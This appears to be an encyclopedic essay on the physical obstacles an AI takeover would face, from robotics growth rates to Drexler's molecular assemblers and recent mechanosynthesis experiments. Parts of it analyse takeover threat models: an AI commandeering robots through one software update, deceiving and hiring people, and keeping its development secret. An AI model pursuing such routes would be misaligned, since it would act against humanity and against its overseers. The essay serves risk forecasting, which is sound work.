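# Physical-world bottlenecks in AI takeover scenarios, from nanotechnology to robotics

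## Why an AI would need physical means, and what can slow it

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes. Most writing on the subject concerns a superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, from engineering to persuasion. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued on his blog Cold Takes that AIs of roughly human ability would be dangerous too, because they could come to outnumber people and hold more resources, and could then act together.

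Either kind of AI would eventually need to act in the physical world. In early accounts, it invents molecular nanotechnology within days or weeks. This proposed technology would build products by placing atoms or molecules one by one under mechanical control. In many later accounts, the AI instead hires people, directs laboratories, and takes over robots and factories. This slower route would give people more time to notice and respond.

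### Why control of computers falls short

An AI with access to every networked computer in the world could copy itself, read private mail, move money, forge messages and shut down services. But it would still depend on physical infrastructure. Chips wear out, and replacements come from factories. Data centres stop without electricity, and power stations need fuel, spare parts and repair crews. Many weapons have no network connection. People who still controlled the chip factories, the power supply and the weapons could retake the computers or switch them off, though doing so might cause them great harm.

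AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI, argues that an AI that killed everyone at once in a society like today's would probably doom itself too, because it needs electricity and people run the power plants.

A RAND report, summarised by The Sociable, gives a related list of requirements. The American research organisation examined three possible routes to human extinction: nuclear war, a pandemic and deliberate heating of the climate. For each route, an AI would need the objective of causing extinction, a connection to key cyber-physical systems (machinery under computer control), the ability to keep running without human maintainers, and the ability to persuade or deceive people into acting for it. Michael Vermeer, a RAND scientist, wrote in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that extinction would be hard for an AI to bring about. Extinction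 is harder to achieve than takeover, though, because an AI could in principle hold lasting control over a living population that kept running the power plants.

Whether an AI would ever form such an objective is a separate debate, about what training instils in AI systems and how well developers can check it. Assuming an AI did make the attempt, the questions about physical means are how long it would take, what would delay it, and whether a more intelligent AI would face the same delays.

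### Actuators, waiting and doubling

An actuator is anything that turns an instruction into physical movement. Robot arms and drones are actuators, and so, in this sense, is a hired person, such as a technician persuaded by email to replace a cable. An AI could gain control of some actuators quickly. A RAND paper on robotics raised the possibility that a single software update could put millions of robots already in use under a hostile AI's control.

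A bottleneck is the step that limits the speed of a whole process, so that speeding up the other steps gains little. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which 20 go on thinking and 80 on waiting for parts to arrive and samples to grow. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster cuts the 20 days to about half an hour. The project still takes 80 days, so the whole has become only 1.25 times faster. Computer scientists know the general rule as Amdahl's law. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes

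1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster, and however large s grows, the result stays below 1/(1 − p).

Part of the 80 days may be serial time, meaning waiting that no amount of parallel work can shorten. The usual example is a cell culture. A thousand incubators can grow a thousand cultures at once, but they can't make any of them ready sooner. Intelligence can still help by reducing the number of waits. If a mediocre researcher needs twenty rounds of two-week experiments to find something and a brilliant one needs five, the search shrinks from forty weeks to ten. Much of the disagreement about physical bottlenecks is over whether a superintelligence would need five rounds, one, or none.

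For anything that grows by copying or reinvestment, the useful quantity is the doubling time, which is how long the amount takes to double. If N0 is the starting amount and T the doubling time, the amount after a time t is

N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/T)

A stock of ten million robots that doubles every year would reach a billion in about 6.6 years, because growing 100-fold takes about 6.6 doublings (2^6.6 is roughly 100). The same growth would take under seven months if the stock doubled every month, and about forty years if it doubled every six years. The starting amount matters much less. Starting with a hundred million robots instead of ten million saves 3.3 doublings, whatever the doubling time. This calculation assumes a constant doubling time, but real growth can speed up as techniques improve or stall when materials run short.

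### Four kinds of bottleneck

People who debate how fast an AI could take over keep returning to four obstacles. One is the need for experiments to learn things no one has measured, such as how an untried material behaves under load or how a new drug acts in the human body. Theory and simulation sometimes make an experiment unnecessary, and a better thinker learns more from each result. How often reasoning can replace experiments varies by field.

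An AI can also know exactly what to do but lack actuators skilled enough to do it. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note on how fast physical output might grow, gives reasons to expect machines to master physical tasks later than cognitive ones. Documents, meeting notes and perhaps screen recordings show how people do office work, whereas data on physical tasks is expensive to gather. Purely virtual tasks also avoid many real-world frictions. Since a robot's skill depends partly on its software, better AI could ease this bottleneck, at least where the motors and sensors are already good enough.

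Limited production capacity is another obstacle, and skill alone does not remove it. A developer can run millions of copies of a powerful model soon after training it, but Forethought points out that making millions of humanoid robots would still take years after the design was perfected. A new factory currently takes one to two years to build. An AI could design better machines and get more from existing ones, but it would still start with the world's present stock of mines, machine tools and assembly lines, and that stock would take time to double.

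The remaining obstacle is that an AI would still depend on people to do the work that machines cannot yet do, and those people may refuse, ask questions, work slowly or call the police. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who writes about forecasting AI, proposed a milestone for the end of this dependence, which is reached when a population of AIs could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans. She thinks this is plausible within five to ten years. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation published in the magazine Asterisk, she added that it would be a late milestone and that weaker ones may matter more for policy. One could ask how many people a population of AIs needs, and whether those people must be experts or could follow the AI's directions.

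The four obstacles trade off against one another. If an AI hires chemists, it gains skilled hands but depends more on people, and if it builds robots to replace the chemists, it needs more production capacity. An estimate that removes only one bottleneck therefore tends to be too fast. Adding up all the delays as if they ran one after another can make the estimate too slow, since an AI could work on several at once.

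### Fast progress in software

In December 2026 the gap between AI's abilities in software and in physical work is unusually wide, and its software abilities are improving fast. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months, or grow roughly tenfold in a year. The post is the November update from METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

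METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains where such figures come from. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks, and records how long they take when they succeed. It then runs each AI model on the same tasks several times and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human working time. The time horizon is the human working time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

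Models' success rates fall gradually as tasks get longer. The average slope in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) implies that each doubling of task length multiplied the odds of failure by about 1.8 on METR's original set of tasks. If that slope still held, a model with a 27-hour horizon would complete about 65 per cent of tasks half that long and 35 per cent of tasks twice that long.

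The 27 hours measure how hard the task is, not how long the model works on its own, as the name leads many readers to think. When models succeed, they usually finish several times faster than the humans did. Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty for the AIs barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the early trend harder to interpret than the recent one, since the leading models passed 30 minutes some time ago.

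For takeover scenarios, the more important limit is that these figures measure only software work. The tasks involve no physical labor or waiting for deliveries. They are self-contained, come with clear instructions, and can mostly be scored by a computer.

The few figures METR has published for physical tasks are much lower or grow more slowly. In its 2025 comparison of domains, METR found that time horizons in software, mathematics and scientific question-answering doubled every two to six months. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving system, the only physical example in the comparison, doubled about every 20 months. METR used a different method for the driving data and warned that any single series was noisy, so the ratio is rough. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. It put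 Claude Opus 4.5's horizon on METR's usual tasks at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a margin of error from under two hours to over twenty. Those models are now a year old or more, and the coffee figure is for a single task, but the gap is too large for the margin of error to explain.

The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years, according to Forethought. If AI time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would double twenty times in that period and grow about a millionfold. That pace is unlikely to last, and robot counts and task difficulty are different kinds of measures, but the comparison shows why forecasts diverge so widely. Forecasters who expect physical capability to follow software closely picture a takeover within months of superintelligence, while those who expect it to follow the growth of factories picture years or decades.

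Which expectation is right depends on the technology. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that researchers have thought hard about how capable AIs might become but have rarely worked out how difficult particular inventions would be for them. It quotes Cotra's prediction that superhuman AIs would probably develop molecular nanotechnology, or something equally dramatic, a year or two after they begin inventing on their own. To test such a claim, Epoch AI proposes choosing one technology, defining it concretely, and stating what the AIs can do, including which actuators they have, before estimating the time or resources they would need.

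To answer the objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would come up with, Epoch AI considers a simpler case of a billion AIs, each at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. If those AIs could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. If they probably could not, the remaining dispute is over which further abilities would make it possible.

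## Drexler's molecular assembler and the dispute over it

Nobody has built the technology in Cotra's prediction. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler did most of the early theoretical design work. His central proposal was the assembler, a molecular machine that would build other machines, including copies of itself. It matters for takeover scenarios because it would get around most physical bottlenecks at once. An AI with assemblers would need few hired workers and little beyond common chemicals. Its stock of machines would double in minutes or hours, whereas the world's stock of robots took six years to double.

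Drexler traced the idea to a talk that the physicist Richard Feynman gave in December 1959. In *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*, Feynman (1960) imagined an operator working a set of remote-controlled hands a quarter of normal size. The operator would use them to make quarter-size tools and then another set of hands at a sixteenth of normal size. Feynman would make ten sets at each step, so the number of machines would grow as their size shrank. A billion lathes at 1/4,000 scale would contain less than 2 per cent of the material in one ordinary lathe.

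Feynman warned that this would be a long and difficult programme, because the operator would have to restore the precision of the tools at every stage. He added that a nut unscrewed from a tiny bolt would not drop off, since gravity hardly matters at that size and molecular attraction makes the parts stick. He then asked whether people might one day arrange individual atoms as they liked, and saw nothing in the laws of physics against it, provided the arrangement was chemically stable. According to Physics Today's *Richard Feynman, the futurists and the nanotechnology initiative*, the scientific literature hardly mentioned the talk until the 1980s.

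Drexler started from biology. Cells already contain molecular machines, such as the ribosome, which reads instructions from a strand of RNA and links amino acids into the matching protein. In *Engines Of Creation* (1986), Drexler expected engineers to learn to design proteins, use protein machines to build tougher machines of ceramic, metal or diamond, and eventually build assemblers that could make almost anything the laws of nature allow. He expected the results to spread across the world within ten to fifty years, of which forty have now passed.

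### How an assembler would place atoms

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reproduces Drexler's 1986 description of a molecular assembler. The assembler looks like a box with a stubby robot arm about a hundred atoms long. Behind the box, a device reads a molecular tape whose bumps trigger the arm's movements, much as punched paper tape once ran machine tools. Conveyors bring in energy and small groups of atoms.

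The arm holds a molecular tool rather than bare atoms. One end of the tool fits the arm, and the other carries a few atoms that are ready to react. The arm presses the loaded end against a chosen spot on the workpiece, the atoms bond there, and the arm swaps the used tool for a fresh one. Forming chemical bonds by mechanically pressing reactive molecules into chosen positions is called mechanosynthesis. In ordinary chemistry, the molecules tumble about in a liquid and react wherever they meet.

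*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) includes one of Drexler's worked examples, in which a tool on a moving arm deposits carbon on a workpiece. The tool holds a very reactive carbon atom by a double bond. The arm moves this atom into a strained bond on the workpiece, where it attaches without any extra push. The arm then twists by 90 degrees, which breaks one half of the double bond, and pulls the tool away, which breaks the other half and leaves the carbon on the workpiece.

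Heat makes it hard to aim. At room temperature every molecular part jitters, and the tip of a floppy arm strays further than the tip of a stiff one. If S is the arm's stiffness, T the absolute temperature and k Boltzmann's constant, the typical displacement of the tip in any one direction is

σ = √(kT/S)

At room temperature, thermal vibration typically moves the tip of an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre by about 0.02 nanometres. If the displacements follow a bell curve, the tip strays seven times that far, nearly the length of a bond between two carbon atoms, only a few times in a trillion. An arm with a hundredth of that stiffness typically strays 0.2 nanometres, more than a bond length, so it can't reliably single out one atom from its neighbours. Drexler therefore designed short, thick arms. He thought designers could keep errors to one in a trillion operations.

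Small machines also run fast. A moving part can travel at roughly the same speed whatever its size, so a part that has a millionth of the distance to cover can do it in a millionth of the time. Drexler's assembler arm is about fifty million times shorter than a human arm and could therefore swing back and forth about fifty million times as often. He assumed only a million operations a second, which he compared to a person moving an arm about once a minute. Some enzymes process molecules at nearly that rate.

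From these figures he worked out how quickly the machine could copy itself. A complete replicator, with several arms, chemical processors and a simple computer, might contain 150 million atoms, but Drexler allowed a billion. At a million atoms a second, one copy takes 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. Because every copy also makes copies, the population doubles 36 times in ten hours, and one machine becomes 2^36, or more than 68 billion. If the atoms are all carbon, these machines together weigh only about a milligram. Eight hours later the population would weigh a tonne, if the chemicals, energy and cooling held out, but the calculation covers only the speed of the arms and not those other limits.

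Drexler later replaced the free-floating replicator with a factory, which he described in *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book with chapters on positional uncertainty, errors and energy loss. As Freitas and Merkle summarise it, a desktop machine weighing about a kilogram takes in a solution of small organic molecules, then sorts and orients them. Tiny production lines, which Drexler called mills, turn the molecules into blocks up to a thousandth of a millimetre across. Robot arms join these into larger and larger blocks. The process has ten stages, each with bigger and slower machines than the last, and would make a one-kilogram product in about an hour. If the factory could make all of its own components, that product could be another factory, although no single device inside it could copy itself.

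### Grey goo

In 1986 Drexler warned that tough artificial "bacteria" able to eat almost anything might outcompete real ones, spread like pollen and turn the biosphere to dust within days. People in the field called this the grey goo problem.

Drexler revised the idea in a 2004 paper with Chris Phoenix, a co-founder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. They argued that the newer design, a factory fixed to a desk and fed with prepared chemicals, would not need to move about or forage, so engineers who only wanted useful products would have no reason to build anything resembling goo. Britain's Royal Society called the paper a retraction, which is too strong. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a review that Nick Beckstead prepared for the Open Philanthropy Project in June 2015, reports that both men still thought runaway replicators physically possible. Someone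 would have to design them deliberately, fitting a mobile factory, a computer, a harvesting system and a processor for raw materials into something too small to clean up. Phoenix thought someone would probably try eventually. Both men expected other dangers, such as cheap mass-produced weapons, to arrive sooner.

The revision is reassuring about accidents. It is much less reassuring about a hostile AI, which would be designing the replicators on purpose.

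### Smalley's fingers and Jones's surfaces

An assembler can work only if mechanical pressure can steer a reaction to the right result, enough such reactions exist to make all the machine's parts, and the finished machine can keep running in its surroundings. Critics have attacked each of these premises, with more success against some than others.

Richard Smalley, who won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for the discovery of football-shaped carbon molecules, doubted that an arm could control a reaction at all. In Scientific American's *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (2001), he predicted that Drexler's robots would never arrive. He argued that whether an atom bonds correctly depends on the exact positions of all the atoms around it, so the machine would need a separate manipulator for each of them. The reaction takes place in a space about a nanometre across, and fingers made of atoms are too fat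 to fit. They are also too sticky, because the atom being moved would bond to the finger and often could not be released in the right spot.

Drexler replied in a 2003 open letter, which Chemical & Engineering News printed that December with three further letters. He wrote that he had never proposed such fingers. His tools carry whole reactive molecules, whose atoms need nothing to hold them except their bonds to their neighbours. His carbon example also deals with the stickiness, at least in theory, because the twist weakens the tool's hold before the arm pulls away.

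Smalley then made a better argument. He granted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but argued that enzymes work in water, and that nothing that works in water can make silicon crystals, steel, or most of the other materials of modern technology. If Drexler wanted the precision of enzymes without the water, he was assuming a branch of chemistry that had eluded chemists for centuries. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would replace the solvent, and if a reaction gave the wrong product, the designer would choose different conditions or a different product. In his last letter, as Baum records, Smalley wrote that the list of conditions and products that would work reliably must be "very, very short".

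Smalley's finger objections have not held up well. GiveWell quotes a 2011 interview with Philip Moriarty, a physicist who moves atoms with scanning probe microscopes and is himself sceptical of molecular manufacturing. Moriarty said that Smalley had misunderstood key parts of mechanosynthesis, and that chemistry driven purely by mechanical force demonstrably works. But he shared the worry about the short list. He thought Drexler had cleverly chosen materials that suit the method, and that nothing justified extending it to nearly every element.

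If assemblers can carry out only a short list of reactions, the claim in *Engines of Creation* that they could make almost anything is false. A self-copying machine might still be possible, because it needs only enough reactions to make its own parts. Whether an assembler could carry out that many is an open question, and in 2015 GiveWell knew of no generally accepted proof or refutation.

Richard Jones, a physicist then at the University of Sheffield, did not think Smalley had decisively refuted Drexler, as sceptics hoped. His own doubts were about the conditions in which the machines would have to work. Drexler scaled down gears and bearings from ordinary engineering, but at the scale of molecules, constant collisions with neighbouring molecules cause violent random movement, called Brownian motion, and surfaces attract each other strongly, as Feynman had noticed with his nut and bolt.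 Living cells use both effects. Random motion in water carries molecules to where they react, and sticky patches pull proteins together into larger structures. A rigid machine would have to resist both. Jones thought that such machines might work only in a narrow range of environments, and that if they needed low temperatures and a vacuum, they would have almost no economic importance.

That last step seems hasty. A factory can supply its own vacuum and cooling, and chip makers already do much of their work in vacuum chambers. The objection is much more serious for a replicator that has to operate outdoors, in rain and soil.

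In 2006, a US National Research Council committee devoted four pages to Drexler's proposal in a review of the federal nanotechnology programme that Congress had requested. According to GiveWell, the committee identified no specific flaw in his calculations but didn't trust them as a forecast. It judged that nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or energy efficiency that such systems would eventually reach. It compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on rocket travel, which later became possible, and to studies of space elevators, which nobody has built. The committee recommended funding experiments that would connect with the theory.

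### The argument from biology

Working cells have always been very good evidence for supporters of assemblers. In 1986 Drexler answered the objection about heat by pointing out that the machinery that copies DNA in some cells makes less than one error in 100 billion operations at ordinary temperatures. Enzymes that proofread the copy help it do this.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, develop this argument in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to their 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence. Algae are solar-powered factories a few thousandths of a millimetre wide that can double in number in less than a day. Their ribosomes will build any protein they receive instructions for. The existence of algae therefore shows that microscopic self-copying factories are possible.

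Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that much better ones are possible. Natural selection is slow: even a mutation that raises fitness by 3 per cent, which is a lot, takes 768 generations on average to spread through a population of 100,000. It also works through small changes that each have to be useful on their own. As a result, one of the giraffe's nerves runs from the brain down the whole neck, around the aorta and back up to the throat, a route that was nearly straight in fish. Selection has also built almost everything from protein. A protein's backbone has strong bonds, but the folded chain is held in shape by weak forces, which Yudkowsky and Soares put at no more than a tenth of the strength of the bonds in diamond. Weak forces suit evolution because a random mutation can alter the shape slightly without ruining it, but an engineer could use diamond. They cite Robert Freitas's 1998 design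 for an artificial red blood cell, essentially a tiny diamond pressure tank, which on paper delivers 236 times as much oxygen as the natural kind for the same volume. They think this exact design might well fail, but expect some design to do hundreds of times better than blood.

Algae are solid evidence that things can copy themselves in water, out of protein and other soft materials, but they provide little evidence about dry machines made of diamond. Drexler conceded in 1986 that no cell makes diamond fibre. So the argument depends on whether evolution failed to produce such machines because it is a poor search process or because the machines don't work at that scale.

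The blogger bhauth defends the second explanation in *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials*, a reply to an earlier comment by Yudkowsky. The most damaging argument in the post is about diamond. Yudkowsky had suggested that enzymes could probably make diamond, and that evolution had never hit on the several mutations needed. Enzymes often join carbon atoms, using nearby chemical groups to stabilize the intermediate stage of the reaction. But each inner carbon atom in diamond has four carbon neighbours, and by the time the fourth has to attach, the other three bonds are locked in place. The usual methods then fail, leaving only highly reactive fragments that an enzyme cannot stabilize. A commenter who had proposed growing diamond by repeated carbon addition reconsidered and agreed that it would be very hard.

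This is a problem for Drexler's original route, in which protein machines lay down the first diamond, but not for mechanosynthesis in a vacuum, where the arm keeps the reactive atom away from everything except its target. However, a replicator the size of a bacterium would then have to maintain an internal vacuum while letting raw materials in, and it would need a source of reactive ingredients. In bhauth's view, making them takes extreme conditions that only large containers can hold. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* includes a design with a sealed vacuum workspace, in which the replicators float in a special chemical bath and stop multiplying when it runs out. That would work in a factory tank, but not for machines that are supposed to rely on sunlight and air.

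The dispute over strength is more evenly balanced. Large pieces of material break at their cracks and flaws, so the strength of individual bonds is a poor guide to theirs. The reply by bhauth cites films of diamond, grown from vapour, that broke at 230 to 410 megapascals, and notes that strong wood can match large diamonds weight for weight. Drexler's figure for large components in *Nanosystems* is above 50,000 megapascals, over a hundred times the best of those films. One commenter answered that precise control over a material's fine structure would bring it close to its theoretical strength. That is right, but making diamond that nearly flawless would first require a working assembler. The strength argument therefore supports claims about what assemblers might make, but it isn't evidence that anyone can build one.

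Yudkowsky and Soares also cite the wheel, counting only three cases in which evolution produced a freely rotating one, all molecular. They take this as a sign that evolution misses designs any engineer would find. bhauth lists several more rotating molecular machines, including enzymes that unwind DNA, and thinks evolution uses rotation where it helps. This weakens the example, but the general point holds without it, since aircraft carry ten thousand times the load of any bird and transistors switch tens of millions of times faster than neurons.

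But aircraft and transistors don't copy themselves. They come out of large factories with long supply chains, and people have beaten biology only by relying on these. Algae are still far better than anything people have made at growing outdoors from air and sunlight, which grey goo would need to do. A designer could try to avoid competing with biology at this by having engineered cells do the copying and using dry machinery only for products that cells can't make. The result would look more like biotechnology than like Drexler's assembler, and the argument from biology supports it much better.

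### Permitted by physics, buildable, and buildable quickly

People on both sides often conflate three claims: that physics permits assemblers, that someone could build them starting from today's tools, and that someone could do so quickly. The evidence is strongest for the first claim, weaker for the second, and weakest for the third.

In 2015, GiveWell found no scientific consensus on whether atomically precise manufacturing is physically possible, but the specialists Beckstead interviewed generally thought some form of it was plausible in principle. This quick review relied mainly on conversations with five people, including Drexler, with whom Beckstead had previously worked, and did not try to settle the technical arguments. But the five also included Jones and Moriarty, and neither claimed that a law of nature ruled out such manufacturing.

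Getting there from existing tools is harder to defend. Drexler's preferred first step is a kind of 3D printer, made of soft biological molecules, that works in solution. It could position things to within about a nanometre, but thermal motion would keep it from placing small molecules accurately. By the formula above, building atom by atom requires stiff arms, which the soft printer can't supply directly. Drexler would replace its parts with stiffer ones in stages while reducing the role of the liquid. Jones called it completely unclear how anyone would make that transition, though he could not rule it out on specific technical grounds. Moriarty preferred to begin with hard materials and scanning probe microscopes, which give good control over single atoms but work extremely slowly.

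Estimates of how long development would take differ widely. Drexler told GiveWell in 2014 that it would be hard to rule out a well-funded, well-organised programme succeeding within ten years. Moriarty's optimistic view was that researchers might build small three-dimensional particles atom by atom in about thirty years, but with no way to scale up the method. He thought anything more advanced was extremely unlikely before then. The interviewees agreed that a close observer of the field would probably see dangerous abilities coming, unless someone developed them in secret. An AI planning a takeover would have a strong incentive to keep such work secret.

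All of these estimates assumed human researchers. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a technology can be possible in principle but still out of reach for the first AIs smarter than people. Their best guess is that a superintelligence could manage it, because they think the task is mostly thinking and expect the testing to be fairly short.

Drexler and Jones disagreed about why progress had been so slow, which bears directly on that guess. Drexler blamed the lack of agreement about whether assemblers were feasible and how to reach them, which left nobody coordinating the work. Jones's explanation was that the science had turned out to be very hard. If Drexler was right, the field mainly lacked design work and organisation, and a capable AI could supply both. If Jones was right, much of what is missing is knowledge of how matter behaves at that scale, and the AI would need laboratories and time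 to get it.

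## The attempt to build diamond atom by atom

Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who wrote *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, hoped to settle the argument by building one of Drexler's factories. They began informally in autumn 2000 at Zyvex, a Texas nanotechnology company. The effort grew into the Nanofactory Collaboration, which by 2010 had 25 participants at 13 institutions in four countries. Participants or their employers funded the work, and the group valued the donated time and equipment at about $200,000 a year up to 2007.

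The goal was a machine, perhaps small enough for a desktop, that would turn natural gas or acetylene into products made of diamondoid. Chemists use "diamondoid" for a family of cage-shaped hydrocarbons, the smallest of which is adamantane, but nanotechnology writers use it for any stiff, strongly bonded material similar to diamond, including sapphire. The Collaboration concentrated on carbon.

Its plan called for four capabilities. Diamond mechanosynthesis would add or remove a few atoms at a time to make parts such as gears. Programmable assembly would join these parts into motors, arms and computers. Massively parallel assembly would run millions of production lines at once, since one line makes far too little to be useful. The fourth was software for designing the parts and testing them in simulation.

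The blogger and computational physicist titotal (2023) reports in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* that the group expected to have mechanosynthesis and both kinds of assembly working by 2023, and nanofactories on the market by 2030. In an estimate published by the Lifeboat Foundation, Freitas put the cost at about $900 million over 16 years, but warned that a badly focused project could easily take twice as long and cost ten times as much. He wanted to have placed carbon at a chosen spot on a diamond surface by the end of the first five years, but the project never got past that step.

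### Placing two carbon atoms in a computer

As far as titotal could tell, every item on the Collaboration's publication list was theoretical or computational. The group spent three years analysing 65 reaction sequences for the most ambitious paper, *A Minimal Toolset for Positional Diamond Mechanosynthesis*. The paper proposed nine molecular tools. The three main ones would remove a hydrogen atom, add a hydrogen atom, and place a pair of carbon atoms.

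Merkle and Freitas had already designed the carbon tool in *Theoretical Analysis of a Carbon-Carbon Dimer Placement Tool for Diamond Mechanosynthesis*. The tool places carbon atoms in pairs. As in Drexler's own example, it has to break its bonds to the pair to release it, which titotal compares to gluing your hand to a brick, gluing the brick to the wall, and then ripping your hand away. The tool's tip consists of fused adamantane cages, with germanium atoms replacing the two carbon atoms that would hold the pair, because germanium should hold it more loosely.

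In March 2004, David Mann, Jingping Peng, Freitas and Merkle published a simulation of this tool at work on diamond. They used density functional theory, a standard approximate method for calculating the energy of a group of atoms. According to titotal's account of the paper, the energy falls by about 3 electronvolts as the tool comes down and the carbon pair bonds to the surface, so this step is easy. Pulling the tool away without the pair then takes about 5 electronvolts, roughly the energy needed to break one strong bond. A machine can supply that much by pulling, but the pull strains the bonds on both sides of the pair, and pulling the tool away with the pair still attached takes only the 3 electronvolts released on the way down.

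In the simulations, the germanium tool failed to leave the pair behind four times out of five, and a silicon version failed every time. Mann and his co-authors considered this good enough for a proof of concept but not for manufacturing. They also found that two loaded tools would fuse if their tips touched, and a tool could ruin itself by pulling hydrogen off its neighbour. Both would be problems for a plan that needs millions of tools side by side.

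The group returned to the problem in 2006 with *Theoretical Analysis of Diamond Mechanosynthesis. Part III*, which simulated the motion of the atoms step by step. The work took more than 100,000 hours of processor time, or over eleven years on a single processor. This time the germanium tool placed its pair successfully both at room temperature and at 80 kelvin (about −193 °C), according to Foresight Institute's *diamond mechanosynthesis modeled on 200 atom surface*. titotal found it odd that the atoms would reliably end up in the higher-energy state, but admitted not knowing enough about how such simulations treat mechanical force. The energies of the end states don't determine the result of a quick pull, which depends on which bond breaks first. Only an experiment could show which simulation was right.

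### Ten months on diamond

The Collaboration had one experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, who had entered the field as a critic. In a 2004 debate he called even the basic carbon-placing reaction "practically near-impossible", asking how anyone would find one invisibly small tool with another. He had lost count of his own experiments in which a molecule stuck permanently to the microscope tip. He also objected to Freitas's proposed way of making the tool, and the two men worked through the objections privately and amicably, according to The Kurzweil Library's *How To Make a Nanodiamond*.

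In June 2008, *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology* (Freitas and Merkle, 2008) responded to an article by Richard Jones, calling several of his objections "well-known research challenges, not showstoppers". Moriarty's experiments began that October with about $3 million for five years, largely from a British research council.

The team spent ten months on diamond and got only a few blurred images. Their atomic force microscope scanned the surface with a very fine tip, and without a sharp image they could not aim at an atom or check the result. Moriarty explained to titotal by email that tips constantly lose their atomic sharpness. On silicon, the operator can restore the tip by applying a voltage pulse or pressing it into the surface, which leaves a fresh silicon point. Diamond is too hard for this, so the team had to move the tip to a metal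 sample, repair it, and bring it back. Good diamond surfaces also take a lot of work to prepare, whereas heating silicon to about 1,200 °C and letting it cool routinely produces large, flat, clean areas.

After about a year the team moved to silicon and did much better, making a switch on the surface that the tip could operate by force alone. This was mechanical control of chemical bonds, but the team had not used it to build anything. A group at Osaka University had already gone further in one respect in 2003, when it used a microscope tip to pull a single atom out of a silicon surface and press it back into the hole, as Freitas noted in his Zyvex Labs patent, *Simple tool for positional diamond mechanosynthesis, and its method of manufacture*.

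The calculations about the carbon tool could not have revealed this obstacle because they assumed a perfect tip above a perfect surface. titotal thinks only an expert in the experimental work could have predicted it. Even an expert may not have, since Moriarty had warned about unreliable tips four years earlier and still thought diamond was worth trying.

### Carbon on silicon

In 2023 titotal judged diamond mechanosynthesis "fairly dead" and guessed that a nanofactory was at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if it was possible at all. Moriarty added that nobody had assembled even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure with a scanning probe. Since then CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company, has published the best results so far in placing atoms by mechanical force. The Canadian Bank Note Company and the Canadian government fund it, and its papers' co-authors include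 Freitas and Merkle.

A scanning tunnelling microscope normally moves a sharp tip over a flat surface and measures the tiny current that crosses the gap. The operator sees the atoms of the surface but not those at the end of the tip, which also affect how a reaction goes. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) describes a reversed setup, with tall molecules scattered over a flat piece of silicon and a blunt silicon probe moving above them. Each molecule acts as a fine tip that images the probe's flat end, and the researchers build on that end. The molecules also serve as the tools, and each can be used for only one operation.

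Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used this method to place carbon. They start with silicon covered by a layer of hydrogen, which keeps the silicon from reacting, and remove two of the hydrogen atoms with voltage pulses. The tool is a small three-legged cage with a germanium atom that holds a pair of carbon atoms under an iodine cap. After removing the cap, they line the tool up with the two bare silicon atoms and turn off the voltage. They repeatedly bring the surfaces together and pull them apart, moving 50 trillionths of a metre closer each time and taking an image after every attempt. When the image changes, they inspect the result with a fresh molecule.

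In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) tried the same tool on bare silicon and designed another to remove silicon atoms. The table gives the three teams' success rates.

| Operation | Temperature | Successes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a hydrogen atom | 4 K | 27 of 28 | Barrera and colleagues |
| Place a carbon pair on bare silicon | 4 K | 107 of 197 (54%) | Blue and colleagues |
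| Place a carbon pair on a prepared site | 4 K | 184 of 197 (93%) | Cowie and colleagues |
| Place a second pair beside the first | 4 K | 71 of 73 (97%) | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend one pair to a four-carbon chain | 4 K | 45 of 49 (92%) | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend the other pair as well | 4 K | 27 of 32 (84%) | Cowie and colleagues |
| Remove a silicon atom with the redesigned tool | 4 K and 77 K | 163 of 163 | Blue and colleagues |

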